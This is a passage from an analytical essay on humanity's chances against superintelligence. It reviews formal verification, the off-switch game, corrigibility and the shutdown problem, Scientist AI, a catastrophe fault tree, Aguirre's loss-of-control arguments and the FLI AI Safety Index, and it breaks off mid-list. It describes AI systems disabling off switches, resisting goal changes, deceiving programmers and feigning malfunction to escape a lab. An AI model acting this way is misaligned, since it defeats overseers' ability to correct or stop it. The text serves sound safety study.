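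In *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, the economist James Miller considers how several superintelligences might act if they were unsure of their future strength. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's observation that younger people don't murder rich pensioners for their money, even when they easily could. They refrain partly because of morality, but also because everyone who gains from markets gains from secure property. Likewise, if AIs killed people and took their property, this could set a precedent, and any AI that later became weak might suffer the same fate. The AIs would give up little by leaving people their tiny share of the universe, and doing so would avoid that risk. Miller adds that AIs might want to keep free markets because prices contain useful information, though he concedes that they could run markets without us.

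Miller's argument is about how AIs would treat each other, whereas the usual case for trade is about what people could sell them. Its weak point is the assumption that mistreating humans would set a precedent for AIs mistreating each other. Young people have a reason to treat the old well because they expect to be old one day, but no AI expects to become human. People also keep cattle while respecting each other's property, and farmers don't worry that this will lead their neighbours to treat them like cattle. Miller himself quotes Yudkowsky's prediction that twenty superintelligences would cooperate with each other and leave humanity out, because people can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

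Miller accepts that this could happen if AIs learned to read each other's code well enough to make binding alliances. He concludes, oddly, that if people can't make AI they can understand, they may be safer making AI that other AIs can't understand either. A reader replied that if people couldn't make AI they understood, they probably couldn't make AI that other AIs wouldn't understand.

Miller also estimates a minimum chance of survival based on alien intervention. He gives a 10% chance that aliens are nearby, a 50% chance that they would stop us from building an AI that would exterminate us, and a 50% chance that they would do so without wiping us out themselves, which multiply to 2.5%. He calls this estimate pessimistic, but it rests partly on the possibility that some objects reported by the US Navy came from other worlds. Someone who doubts that could reasonably choose a much lower figure.

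Miller tentatively puts humanity's chance of survival at between 10% and 40%, and thinks our best hope is that misaligned superintelligences would find some practical benefit in keeping us around. Respect for property would guarantee our survival only if no AI could ever become strong enough to ignore the others, and no alliance of AIs could ever find a way to protect its own members without protecting us.

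## Whether safety could be proved in advance

Moral insight, trade and respect for property could protect people only if a superintelligence had suitable goals or needs. A mathematical proof that a machine will never do anything that ends the human species would protect them whatever the machine's goals or needs, because no amount of intelligence lets a system do what is provably impossible.

Testing can't prove that an AI is safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They would like better theory to make AI safer, as it has made bridges safer. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the failure rate has since fallen below 0.4% per decade.

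### A model, a specification and a proof

Dalrymple and colleagues call their approach "guaranteed safe AI". It combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, with a safety specification, which defines exactly which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks a proof that the AI will meet the specification if the world model is accurate. The proof may show only that the probability of a violation is below some limit. For a machine that makes DNA, the model would relate sequences to diseases, the specification would set a maximum risk, and the machine would make a sequence only if the verifier confirmed that its risk was below that maximum.

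Proofs are much easier to check than to find, so people could let an AI they didn't trust write both a program and a proof that the program was safe. They would need to understand only the checker, which would reject any false proof, however clever or hostile the AI was. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, mention a checker of only 300 lines that can check proofs from nearly all of mathematics.

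It is hard to prove much about the neural networks in today's AI. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) attributes this to the networks being highly non-linear models of often chaotic processes, such as human behaviour. Tegmark and Omohundro propose using neural networks to discover good methods, then having AI rewrite those methods as ordinary programs that a verifier can check. They admit that an AI may need roughly human-level intelligence to turn everything it knows into such programs, and by then it might be too late.

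A proof also protects people only from the system it covers, and somebody else could build another. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want a worldwide standard under which powerful chips would run only programs that carry a proof of safety. DNA synthesisers, drones and chip factories would have similar restrictions. Even if the proofs were perfect, people would still depend on every government and chip maker to follow the standard.

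Tegmark and Omohundro argue that only a proof of safety is enough. Computers have a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it. This is true, but failing to find a proof doesn't mean that none exists. A system could be safe even though every proof of its safety is too long for anyone to write down.

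### Whether the model matches the world

The usual objection is that we can prove things about a model of the world but not about the world itself. Andrew Dickson makes this case in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024). For the Perseverance rover's Mars landing in 2021, engineers used formal methods to show that the landing software had no internal bugs of certain kinds, but they proved nothing about the parachute, the weather or a faulty transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only a fifth of the risk.

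Living things are much harder to model than spacecraft. Dickson notes that in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells and a virus may take years to do harm. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that proofs of biological safety would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. One of Dickson's critics points out that nobody has to simulate a whole body to prove that a machine can't make certain known pathogens. Such a proof would be worth having, but it wouldn't stop a superintelligence from inventing a new pathogen.

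Existing proofs about AI agents have similar gaps. *Containment Verification* (2026) describes guarantees that hold whatever an agent's goals are, because they restrict the actions that can pass from the agent to the outside world. But they apply to a model of the software that leaves out timing, hardware faults and unintended channels of communication. They also cover only what people can express as rules about those actions. A rule can stop an agent from deleting a file, but it is much harder to write one that stops it from persuading someone else to delete the file.

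Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI can plan well enough to be a serious danger, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because an AI needs an accurate model only of the plan it chooses, while a proof has to cover every plan it might choose.

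They also suggest including the model's possible errors in the guarantee. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, then a policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With a one in a million chance of error each day, the guaranteed chance of safety is about 99.6% over ten years but only about 69% over a thousand. The true chance could be higher, but the guaranteed chance shrinks towards zero as the period gets longer.

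People are especially hard to predict. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the model list everything a person might do and that the proof hold in every case. But if the list is complete, hardly anything is provably harmless, because somebody might respond even to an accurate weather forecast by starting a war. If the list leaves out such responses, the proof applies only if nobody responds in those ways, and an extraordinarily persuasive superintelligence could get someone to do so.

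Even the laws of physics that a safety proof relies on might turn out to be wrong. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suspects that such a proof could become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that present theories are extremely accurate in ordinary conditions, and that the specification could require the AI to stay within those conditions. A more practical worry is that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

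### Saying exactly what must not happen

Even with a perfect model of the world, we would have to state in mathematical terms that people must survive and not come to harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a starting point for defining harm. Each outcome gets a value between 0 and 1, and each situation has a default value that represents what is normal. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than the default when some alternative would have led to a better one. For example, a doctor might choose between a drug that leaves a patient at 0.8 and one that leaves the patient at 0.4. Giving the worse drug is harmful if the default is 0.6, but not if it is 0.3. The definition therefore works only once somebody has put a value on every outcome and decided what counts as normal. Dalrymple and colleagues say that doing this for a complex world is, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

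If we required only survival, for instance that at least a billion people be alive at every moment, a machine could comply by keeping a billion people unconscious in tanks. Few people would call that machine safe. If we add that people must be awake and free, we need an exact definition of freedom. And if people freely chose to have so few children that the population would fall below a billion, the machine would have to break one rule or the other.

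We could instead choose a specification that is much stricter than necessary but easy to state. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI that only exchanges formal statements with a theorem-proving program and never learns to talk to people about anything else. Such a machine could be very useful, but its makers would give up most of what people want from a superintelligence to make it safe. Tegmark and Omohundro also begin with easier requirements, such as that nobody can log into a computer without valid credentials, and leave "don't drive humanity extinct" for later.

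Proving theorems has become much easier. Tegmark and Omohundro report that in 2022 an AI system could prove 82.6% of the theorems in a standard collection, and AI now produces computer-checked proofs of theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. But mathematicians had already stated those theorems exactly, and nobody has defined human safety that precisely. A correct proof won't protect people if it proves the wrong statement. *Containment Verification* describes a small example, in which a specification passed every check but left unmonitored the behaviour it was supposed to control.

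Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could also help with specifications by proposing them, criticising them and finding cases where two of them conflict. People would still have to decide which specification was right in each case, and notice if the AI had withheld the most important cases.

### Why no checker can judge every program

Some people think a known limit on what anyone can prove about programs rules out proofs of safety altogether. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) proves that no general procedure can decide for every program whether running it will harm people.

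The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose we had a perfect harm checker, which could determine whether any given program would harm people. For any program T, we could write a new program that runs T in isolation and then, if T stops, does something harmful. The new program would harm people exactly when T stops, so we could use the checker to determine whether T stops. This would work for every T, which Turing showed to be impossible, so a perfect harm checker can't exist.

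Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example based on Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two prime numbers. A program tests 4, 6, 8 and so on, and does something forbidden only if it finds an exception. The program is safe if the conjecture is true, but nobody has proved it. We could watch the program behave well for a million steps without learning whether it always will.

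This doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe. A program that prints "hello" and then stops is obviously harmless. Similarly, no general method can determine, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers, but x + 2 = 5 has the solution x = 3.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal methods work for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They argue that these methods don't help with superintelligence, because it could run any program and would take the state of the whole world as its input. But an operating system can also run any program, and Tegmark and Omohundro point out that people have proved properties of a complete one, seL4. The complexity of the world is a real difficulty, but it is the modelling problem Dickson describes and has little to do with the halting problem.

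A gatekeeper can also avoid judging every program by refusing any that comes without a proof that it is harmless. It will then turn away some harmless programs, but if its rules are sound it will never let a harmful one through. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this solution by definition, because they count a superintelligence as containable only if the gatekeeper also allows all of its harmless actions.

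Pérez-Acle shows that any sound rulebook n bits long will fail to approve some safe program of about the same length. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, however, such cases were deliberately constructed rather than typical. The theorem limits how many safe programs we can approve, but it doesn't make the approved ones any less safe.

### The off-switch game

We might also be safe if we could prove that an AI would always let people switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which the Future of Life Institute helped to fund, gives conditions under which it would. In the game, a robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only goal is to do what is best for the person, but it isn't sure whether the plan is good or bad.

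Suppose the robot thinks that the plan is worth +10 to the person with a probability of 0.6 and −20 with a probability of 0.4. If the person judges correctly, the robot's three choices have these expected values:

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Waiting for the person: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

A person who judges correctly will stop the robot's plan only if it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for such a person to decide is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and that it is better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

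Real people make mistakes. If the person errs with probability e, a good plan goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e.

This is above zero when e is below 3/7, or about 43%. If the person errs more often than that, the robot switches itself off, which does no damage.

A robot is more dangerous when it is more confident in its plan. Suppose it gives the plan a 90% chance of being good. Acting at once is now worth 7 and waiting is worth 9 − 11e, so the robot will ignore the person if it thinks they err more than about 18% of the time. If it is 99% confident, that threshold falls to about 2%. If it is certain, it will ignore anyone who might ever wrongly stop a good plan. Ignoring the person is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool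 shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

A superintelligence might consider all people as unreliable as toddlers in judging what is good for them. As it learned more about people, it would become surer of what they want and notice more of their mistakes. If its confidence were justified, people would lose little when it ignored them. But they would most need to switch it off when it was confident and wrong, which is also when it would be least willing to let them.

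A robot that has no idea what people want is useless, so designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that adding more uncertainty than the evidence warrants makes the robot more willing to wait but less valuable, especially when it has many options. Companies would therefore be under pressure to build more confident machines.

The result also depends on the person being the robot's only source of information. Otherwise, the robot might disable the switch, find out for itself whether the plan was good, and then decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out what the robot would do for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. It calls the original paper's assumptions about both typically unrealistic.

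Most importantly, the game assumes that the robot's final goal is the person's good. A machine with a different final goal, such as making paperclips, would still have a reason to disable the switch, so the off-switch game doesn't show that we would be safe from it. The game does give us a reason to build machines that try to do what we want but are unsure what that is.

### An AI with no goals of its own

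Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, would rather not give a powerful AI any goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, of which he is the lead author, proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but doesn't try to bring anything about. It could speed up research and help people design safer AI. It could also serve as a guardrail, by estimating how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the risk is too high.

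Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, explain how training might produce Scientist AI. A language model learns to write as people do, and may pick up their drives. Scientist AI would instead treat what people write as evidence to explain. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company stating that its product is safe. The training data would record only that the company said so, and the AI would have to estimate separately whether the product was safe.

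Developers would also never reward Scientist AI for the effects of its answers. If they scored it on whether its published election forecasts came true, it might learn to make forecasts that swayed voters. Instead, it would learn from a fixed set of data, so it would gain nothing by influencing events.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most

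C × R.

All the predictors that training could start from can be sorted into groups whose members fit the data equally well. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a predictor could cause a complicated disaster only by giving many false answers that fit together. They also argue that C is small because nothing in training rewards disasters. Both arguments are plausible, but nobody has yet built a full Scientist AI and measured either number.

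One objection is that the network might develop hidden goals anyway. Bengio and colleagues reply that a network with such goals would either reveal them in its explanations or have to give consistently wrong answers, which training penalises. They concede that the network might have beliefs it can't put into words, which could go unnoticed. Their guarantee also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or dangers that the data give no reason to expect.

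The guardrail also needs a definition of harm, which brings back the problem of specification. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition able to withstand optimisation pressure would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". They think theirs can be imperfect because it affects the guardrail but not the predictor's training. This is a fair defence of the predictor, but if the guardrail had to restrain a superintelligent agent, that agent would benefit from finding harmful actions the definition had missed.

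Even if Scientist AI works perfectly, its success wouldn't show whether people would survive a superintelligence with different goals, because it has no goals. Building only AI without goals may be the wisest course, provided that everyone does it. But somebody could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by acting on its answers, as with Armstrong's oracle. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't prevent people from using the predictor as part of an agent.

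## What research backed by the Future of Life Institute has contributed

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which helped fund the off-switch game, is a non-profit that the physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn and others set up in 2014. It funds research on AI safety, rates AI companies and campaigns against building superintelligence, and its leaders write on these subjects. This work varies greatly in its value as evidence. Anyone can check a proof, whoever paid for it, and judge an essay by its arguments. A rating or a petition mainly shows what the people who graded or signed it believe.

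### The 2015 grants

In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI safe and beneficial. Leading researchers from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed it, and Elon Musk then gave $10 million for a research programme. FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* reports that FLI received proposals from nearly 300 applicants and chose 37 teams to share about $7 million. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, contributed $1,186,000 of this after deciding that Musk's money would not cover all the good proposals.

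Much of the programme had little to do with superintelligence. Some teams studied autonomous weapons, the economic effects of AI, or how robots could explain their decisions. Nick Bostrom received $1.5 million for a research centre on AI strategy. Owain Evans studied how a machine could learn what people want by watching them, even though they procrastinate and make mistakes. Paul Christiano proposed a machine that would make the decisions its human operator would have made if involved. Such a machine could be dangerous if it predicted those decisions wrongly.

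Open Philanthropy was pleased with the choice of projects but warned that the research might contribute nothing useful, a risk it saw in the whole field at the time. It noted that deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, was somewhat under-represented among the winners. FLI planned to spend the remaining $4 million on whichever areas looked most promising. In 2018 it made a smaller round of grants for work on the safety of human-level AI, and it later began funding doctoral and postdoctoral fellowships with money from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

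A paper's appearance on FLI's website doesn't show that FLI paid for it. For example, FLI republished *From the MIRI Blog* (Bensinger, 2015), a summary of Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model of resource-taking that mentions no FLI grant.

### A machine that accepts correction

One of the 2015 grants went to Benya Fallenstein, a researcher at MIRI, who wanted to know how to build a powerful AI that would let people correct its mistakes. *Aligning Superintelligence With Human Interests* (Marquart, 2017), an article for FLI's website, explains the project with the example of a superintelligence that has to cure cancer "without doing anything bad". People understand that phrase because they share a culture, but the machine might not. It might steal resources, build robotic laboratories all over the natural world, or kidnap people to experiment on.

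So adding a warning to the machine's instructions may not be enough. The example is slightly dated, because today's language models can interpret such warnings but don't always give them enough weight.

If the machine's makers noticed the problem and tried to switch it off or change its goal, the machine would have the same reason to resist as Omohundro's chess robot. Fallenstein wanted to make AI "corrigible", meaning that it would treat its own goals as unfinished and help its programmers fix them, even if it could prevent the changes. She wanted a machine with no reason to deceive its programmers, not just one whose attempts would fail.

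Her team began with a small version of this called the shutdown problem. The task is to find preferences that make a machine shut down when somebody presses a button, but give it no reason to cause or prevent the press.

To see why this is hard, suppose a machine expects to score 10 if it carries on working, and its designers give it a score of s for shutting down when somebody presses the button. If s is 8, the machine gains 2 by keeping people away from the button. If s is 12, it gains 2 by tricking somebody into pressing it. It has a reason to interfere unless s is exactly 10. The score it expects from carrying on changes all the time, so the designers would have to keep adjusting s to match it.

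A machine with these preferences would be indifferent both to whether anybody pressed the button and to whether the button worked. If the button broke and repairing it took any effort, the machine would leave it broken. It might also build other machines that had no button. Marquart reports that the research has led to partial solutions, and this idea is a good example. The shutdown problem is harder than the off-switch game because the machine may not have the goal of doing what is best for people.

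The project's largest result, according to Marquart, was "logical induction", a method of reasoning about mathematical questions that nobody has yet answered. Scott Garrabrant led this work. One such question is what the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is, which nobody has enough computing power to find. A sensible person would give each of the ten digits a 10% chance, but standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because it assumes we already know everything that follows from what we know.

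Garrabrant's team treated probabilities as the prices of bets. A bet on a mathematical statement pays 1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The prices are good enough if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the price of a bet that a digit of π is a 7 stayed at 0.2 for increasingly distant digits. A trader who kept selling these bets would make an average of about 0.1 per bet, because only a tenth would pay out. The price therefore has to settle near 0.1, unless there is a quick way to predict the digits.

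The team proved that an algorithm can meet this standard. It gives high probabilities to provable statements and low probabilities to disprovable ones, long before anyone could find the proofs. It also learns to trust its own future beliefs without paradox. This matters for an AI that rewrites itself, because Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent, sufficiently strong proof system can prove its own consistency. An AI that acted only on proofs would therefore struggle to show that it could rely on a successor as powerful as itself. FLI gave another 2015 grant to Ramana Kumar, who planned to build software for studying this problem.

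Logical induction is impressive mathematics, but the algorithm is much too slow to be practical, and a paperclip maximiser could reason this way just as well as a friendly machine could. Fallenstein's team thought that early smarter-than-human systems might do some of the remaining safety research if people could trust the results. That would require at least one trustworthy AI before anyone had fully solved the problem of making AI trustworthy. The project contributed to the question of survival mainly by showing that our ability to switch an AI off is not guaranteed, and by explaining exactly what is missing.

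### Which events must occur together

FLI also paid for part of the research in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016), according to its acknowledgements. The paper presents a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to study accidents at nuclear power plants. The accident goes at the top, with its possible causes below it, then the causes of those causes, and so on. AND joins events that must all happen, and OR joins events that would each be enough.

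In their diagram, a catastrophe requires six conditions:

1. It is possible for an AI to become superintelligent by improving itself.
2. People create an AI that can do this.
3. Containment fails, and the AI becomes able to dominate the world.
4. People try to make its goals safe and fail, or don't try.
5. The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting on its goals.

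If each of the six conditions had a 50% chance of holding, independently of the rest, the chance of catastrophe would be only 1.6% (0.5⁶). If people had already built a superintelligence and failed to make its goals safe, only containment, deterrence, or a change in the AI's own goals could prevent a catastrophe, and the chance would be 12.5% (0.5³). The conditions are also not independent. Bostrom argues that nobody could deter a superintelligence able to dominate the world. If he is right, deterrence always fails when containment does, and the chance rises to 25%.

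In the containment branch, such a failure happens only if the limits on the AI's self-improvement fail and the measures that contain the superintelligence afterwards fail too. The limits might fail because the AI improves too quickly for anyone to intervene, or because it improves slowly and people still don't stop it. The containment measures might fail because its makers never used any, or because the AI escapes. Suppose an AI rewrites its own software over a weekend in a laboratory with no internet connection. It then pretends to malfunction, and an engineer connects it to another computer to find the fault. This could lead to a catastrophe only if the AI also has unsafe goals and nothing deters it from pursuing them.

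Barrett and Baum first join the failure of the limits and the failure of the containment measures with "or", but in the next sentence they join them with "and". If the failures are independent and each has a 50% chance, the chance of at least one is 75%, while the chance of both is 25%. "And" must be right, because a superintelligence that people have contained can't dominate the world.

The researchers list four kinds of safety measure that designers could build into an AI before it starts to improve itself. These are safe goals, goals that stay the same as it improves, openness to further training, and anything else that might help. The researchers say they don't know whether any one of these would make the AI safe or whether it would need all four. If each measure has an independent 50% chance of failing, the probability that the AI is unsafe is about 6% in the first case and 94% in the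 second. Two people could therefore agree on how reliable each measure is and still disagree widely about the danger.

The diagram can't show how likely a catastrophe is, because it contains no probabilities. Baum's grant was for a project to estimate them, but Barrett and Baum thought that doing so rigorously would take much more research than they could fit into one paper. They also cover only AI that improves itself. They count extinction and some other outcomes as catastrophes, but not humanity's loss of control in itself, although they note that other people might count that too.

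### Whether anyone can define a goal that keeps people in existence

In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Tegmark (2014) asked whether we could give a superintelligence a final goal that would make it protect people forever. He helped set up FLI that year and is its president, but the paper acknowledges no funder, so it is better to treat it as his own work than as research that FLI paid for.

A chess program can have an exact goal because a chess game has rules and an end, but a superintelligence might shape the future of the whole universe. Tegmark thinks that a well-defined goal for it would have to specify how every particle should be arranged at the end of time, and that there may be no end of time in physics. Scoring every possible arrangement of particles instead would also be hard. There are more than a googolplex of them (a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros), and most contain no stars,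 planets or people, so our preferences give us little basis for scoring them.

A vaguer goal might stop making sense as the machine learned more. Tegmark imagines an AI whose goal is to get as many human souls as possible into heaven. At first it encourages compassion and churchgoing. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of people and finds that there are no souls, so its goal becomes meaningless. Tegmark worries that the same could happen to a goal such as making human life as meaningful as possible.

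Some goals would stay well defined because they refer only to physical quantities. An AI could maximise entropy, the universe's computing capacity, or its own ability to predict the future. But people are a historical accident and not the best way to achieve any of these, so an AI with such a goal could do better by getting rid of us. Tegmark concludes that nobody has yet found a final goal that is both definable and desirable.

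That conclusion seems right, but the claim that a precisely defined goal would lead to our elimination goes too far. Tegmark's own list of definable goals includes maximising the share of the universe's matter that is in the form of human beings. An AI with this goal would fill the universe with human bodies. That future would be horrible, and perhaps nobody in it would be conscious, but the AI would have no reason to eliminate the bodies.

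We may also need less precision than Tegmark demands. People could still ask for a glass of water after they discovered that it is H₂O. "Living human being" seems more like "water" than like "soul", because we can be fairly sure that living human beings exist. The concept would be less reliable in strange cases, such as a software copy of a person, and a superintelligence could create a great many such cases.

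Tegmark also doubts that an AI would keep its goals as it became more intelligent, since people often change theirs as they learn. An AI that understood how it came to want to protect people might find that goal banal and work around it, as people work around natural selection with contraceptives. If so, even a friendly superintelligence wouldn't guarantee our survival. By the same reasoning, a paperclip maximiser might abandon its goal, so Tegmark's doubt also weakens confident predictions that an unfriendly AI would destroy us.

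### Aguirre's case that people would lose control

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and another of FLI's founders, argues in *Control Inversion* (2025) that humanity is on course to build superintelligent systems that it can't control. He says meaningful human control requires that people be able to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, overrule its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He gives three arguments that this much control over a superintelligence is essentially unattainable.

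His first argument is that controlling a machine means being in a contest with it, and that people would lose to an opponent that was faster and better at strategy. Fallenstein's research suggests a reply, because a corrigible machine would help people correct it, so there would be no contest. But nobody yet knows how to build such a machine.

Aguirre's second argument applies even to a perfectly aligned AI. He compares people in charge of a superintelligence to a chief executive who experiences time 50 times more slowly than the rest of the company. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the staff live through 400 hours, or ten ordinary working weeks. Clark (2025) writes in *Import AI 435* that well-meaning employees would find ways around an executive who was hardly ever available, and would gradually take over the decisions. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls the analogy "quite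 persuasive".

An obvious way to supervise AI that works faster than people is to use other AI. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, a forum post, quotes the essay it criticises as arguing that each generation of controllable AI can help to control the next, perhaps indefinitely. This could solve the problem of speed, but people would depend on every generation keeping the next under control. If each had a 99% chance of doing so, the chance of 50 successes in a row would be only about 60%. The odds would be better if people could notice and fix a failure in time.

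Another reply is that people can be in control without making every decision. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that control depends on who has it and at what level. A teacher can be in control of a class without choosing every word the pupils write. Similarly, Aguirre's slow executive might still decide what the company was for. But it also follows that his five requirements aren't enough for humanity as a whole to be in control, because the engineers of a single company could meet all five while everybody else had no say.

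Aguirre's third argument is that companies may fail to use strong controls on AI even if such controls exist, because they are racing each other, they have economic reasons to delegate more and more to their systems, and some systems might start to spread on their own.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) gives a more hopeful view, predicting that physical experiments and official approvals will slow down even a superintelligence. If a project takes people ten months of thinking and two months of waiting for a permit, an AI that did all the thinking in a day would still have to wait two months, so it would finish only about six times as fast. Society would therefore have more time to react than the AI's intelligence suggests. But according to the paper, these safeguards can't stop an AI that bypasses the institutions and uses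 its control over machinery before anyone responds. They also work only while people insist on them, and Aguirre's third argument gives reasons to expect that companies won't.

Aguirre allows that people might achieve control by formally verifying systems, building them with extreme care and expanding their abilities gradually, though this would be almost the opposite of how companies work now. Bales writes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that some of the ways AI might gain power are speculative, and that it would take more work to show that radical disempowerment is likely.

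Aguirre's arguments, if they are right, show that people would be disempowered, not that they would die out. In his earlier essay *Keep the Future Human*, he likewise predicted that superintelligence would mean "the end of a human-run world". A perfectly aligned superintelligence outside human control would presumably keep people alive. But losing control would remove a safeguard, because people's survival would then depend on the superintelligence's goals and what it would gain by sparing them.

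### What the AI Safety Index grades

Twice a year, the Future of Life Institute gives leading AI companies letter grades for their safety practices. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies and six subjects. The companies did worst in "existential safety", which is about their preparations for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

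FLI's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, although not every expert graded every subject. To grade existential safety, they considered whether a company had published a credible strategy, whether it monitored and controlled its own models, what safety research it published, and how much it helped outside researchers. Each expert decided how much weight to give these factors, and FLI averaged the grades.

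The experts found that even the three best companies had "no explicit safety strategy" for this danger. One expert objected to companies relying on examining their models' inner workings, because "detection is not prevention". The experts also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their promises to stop if their systems became too dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they support the option of a pause, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support one, but only if other well-resourced companies, including those in China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. Such promises would not reliably prevent a company from building a dangerous superintelligence.

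A grade doesn't measure how likely a company is to cause human extinction. A company with no plan gets an F even if it has no prospect of building superintelligence, which is worse than the D+ given to a company with a weak plan and an excellent chance of building it. Several reviewers described Anthropic and OpenAI, which got the highest grades in this subject, as "racing towards recursive self-improvement, risking an irreversible loss of control". The grades also can't distinguish very well between companies that do little about safety and those that just don't say much about their work on it. FLI acknowledges that it can't independently verify what companies report.

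The choice of experts may also affect the grades. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, FLI has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and several of the panel's members share its concerns. One of them, Stuart Russell, led a project in FLI's 2015 programme and wrote a research agenda with Tegmark. A panel of sceptics might have given higher grades, or decided the subject wasn't worth grading. The companies have interests of their own. Mistral, which came last overall, told Axios that the Index penalises companies for letting customers adapt and control their models.

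### An institute that has taken a side

FLI didn't always oppose building superintelligence. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Tegmark (2016) "vigorously" rejected the charge that their agenda was anti-AI, and said they believed researchers could make AI's effects beneficial. FLI now wants to prohibit superintelligence, at least for the time being. Aguirre says *Keep the Future Human* isn't FLI's official position, but that the two are compatible.

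This commitment is a good reason to check how FLI chooses its experts and questions, but it doesn't affect whether a theorem is true. The research it funded also doesn't all support the same conclusion. The off-switch game and Fallenstein's project were both searches for ways to make AI safer, not for proof that it would be deadly. A funder can still influence a field by choosing which questions to fund, and FLI has mostly funded research on how AI might go wrong and how to prevent it.

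FLI stated its present position in the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can do so safely and stay in control, and until the public strongly supports it. Meeting these conditions would not guarantee safety, since scientists could agree that a machine was safe and be wrong. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among its many signatories.

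One of the 37 indicators in the AI Safety Index is whether a company has endorsed the Statement. A company trying to build superintelligence can therefore lose marks for declining to support a ban on its own project. This indicator is in the information sharing category, so it doesn't explain the poor grades for existential safety.

The signatures show that many well-informed people think the danger is serious enough to justify a ban, but not how likely they think extinction is. Someone could sign because they expected extinction, because they thought a 1% chance of it was too high, or because they were worried about losing control of a machine that would keep everyone alive.

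## How likely experts think survival is

Experts' estimates of the chance that AI will kill everyone range from well below 1% to 50% or more. The range is wide partly because experts disagree and partly because they are answering different questions. Their estimates may differ in whether they count loss of control as well as extinction, and in whether they cover ten years or several thousand. Most also allow for the possibility that nobody builds a superintelligence.

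### Four ways people might survive

Most writers on the danger describe how AI might destroy us. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, a paper in the journal Philosophy of AI, ask instead how we might survive. They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then describe four "survival stories", in each of which one of the premises is false:

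- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
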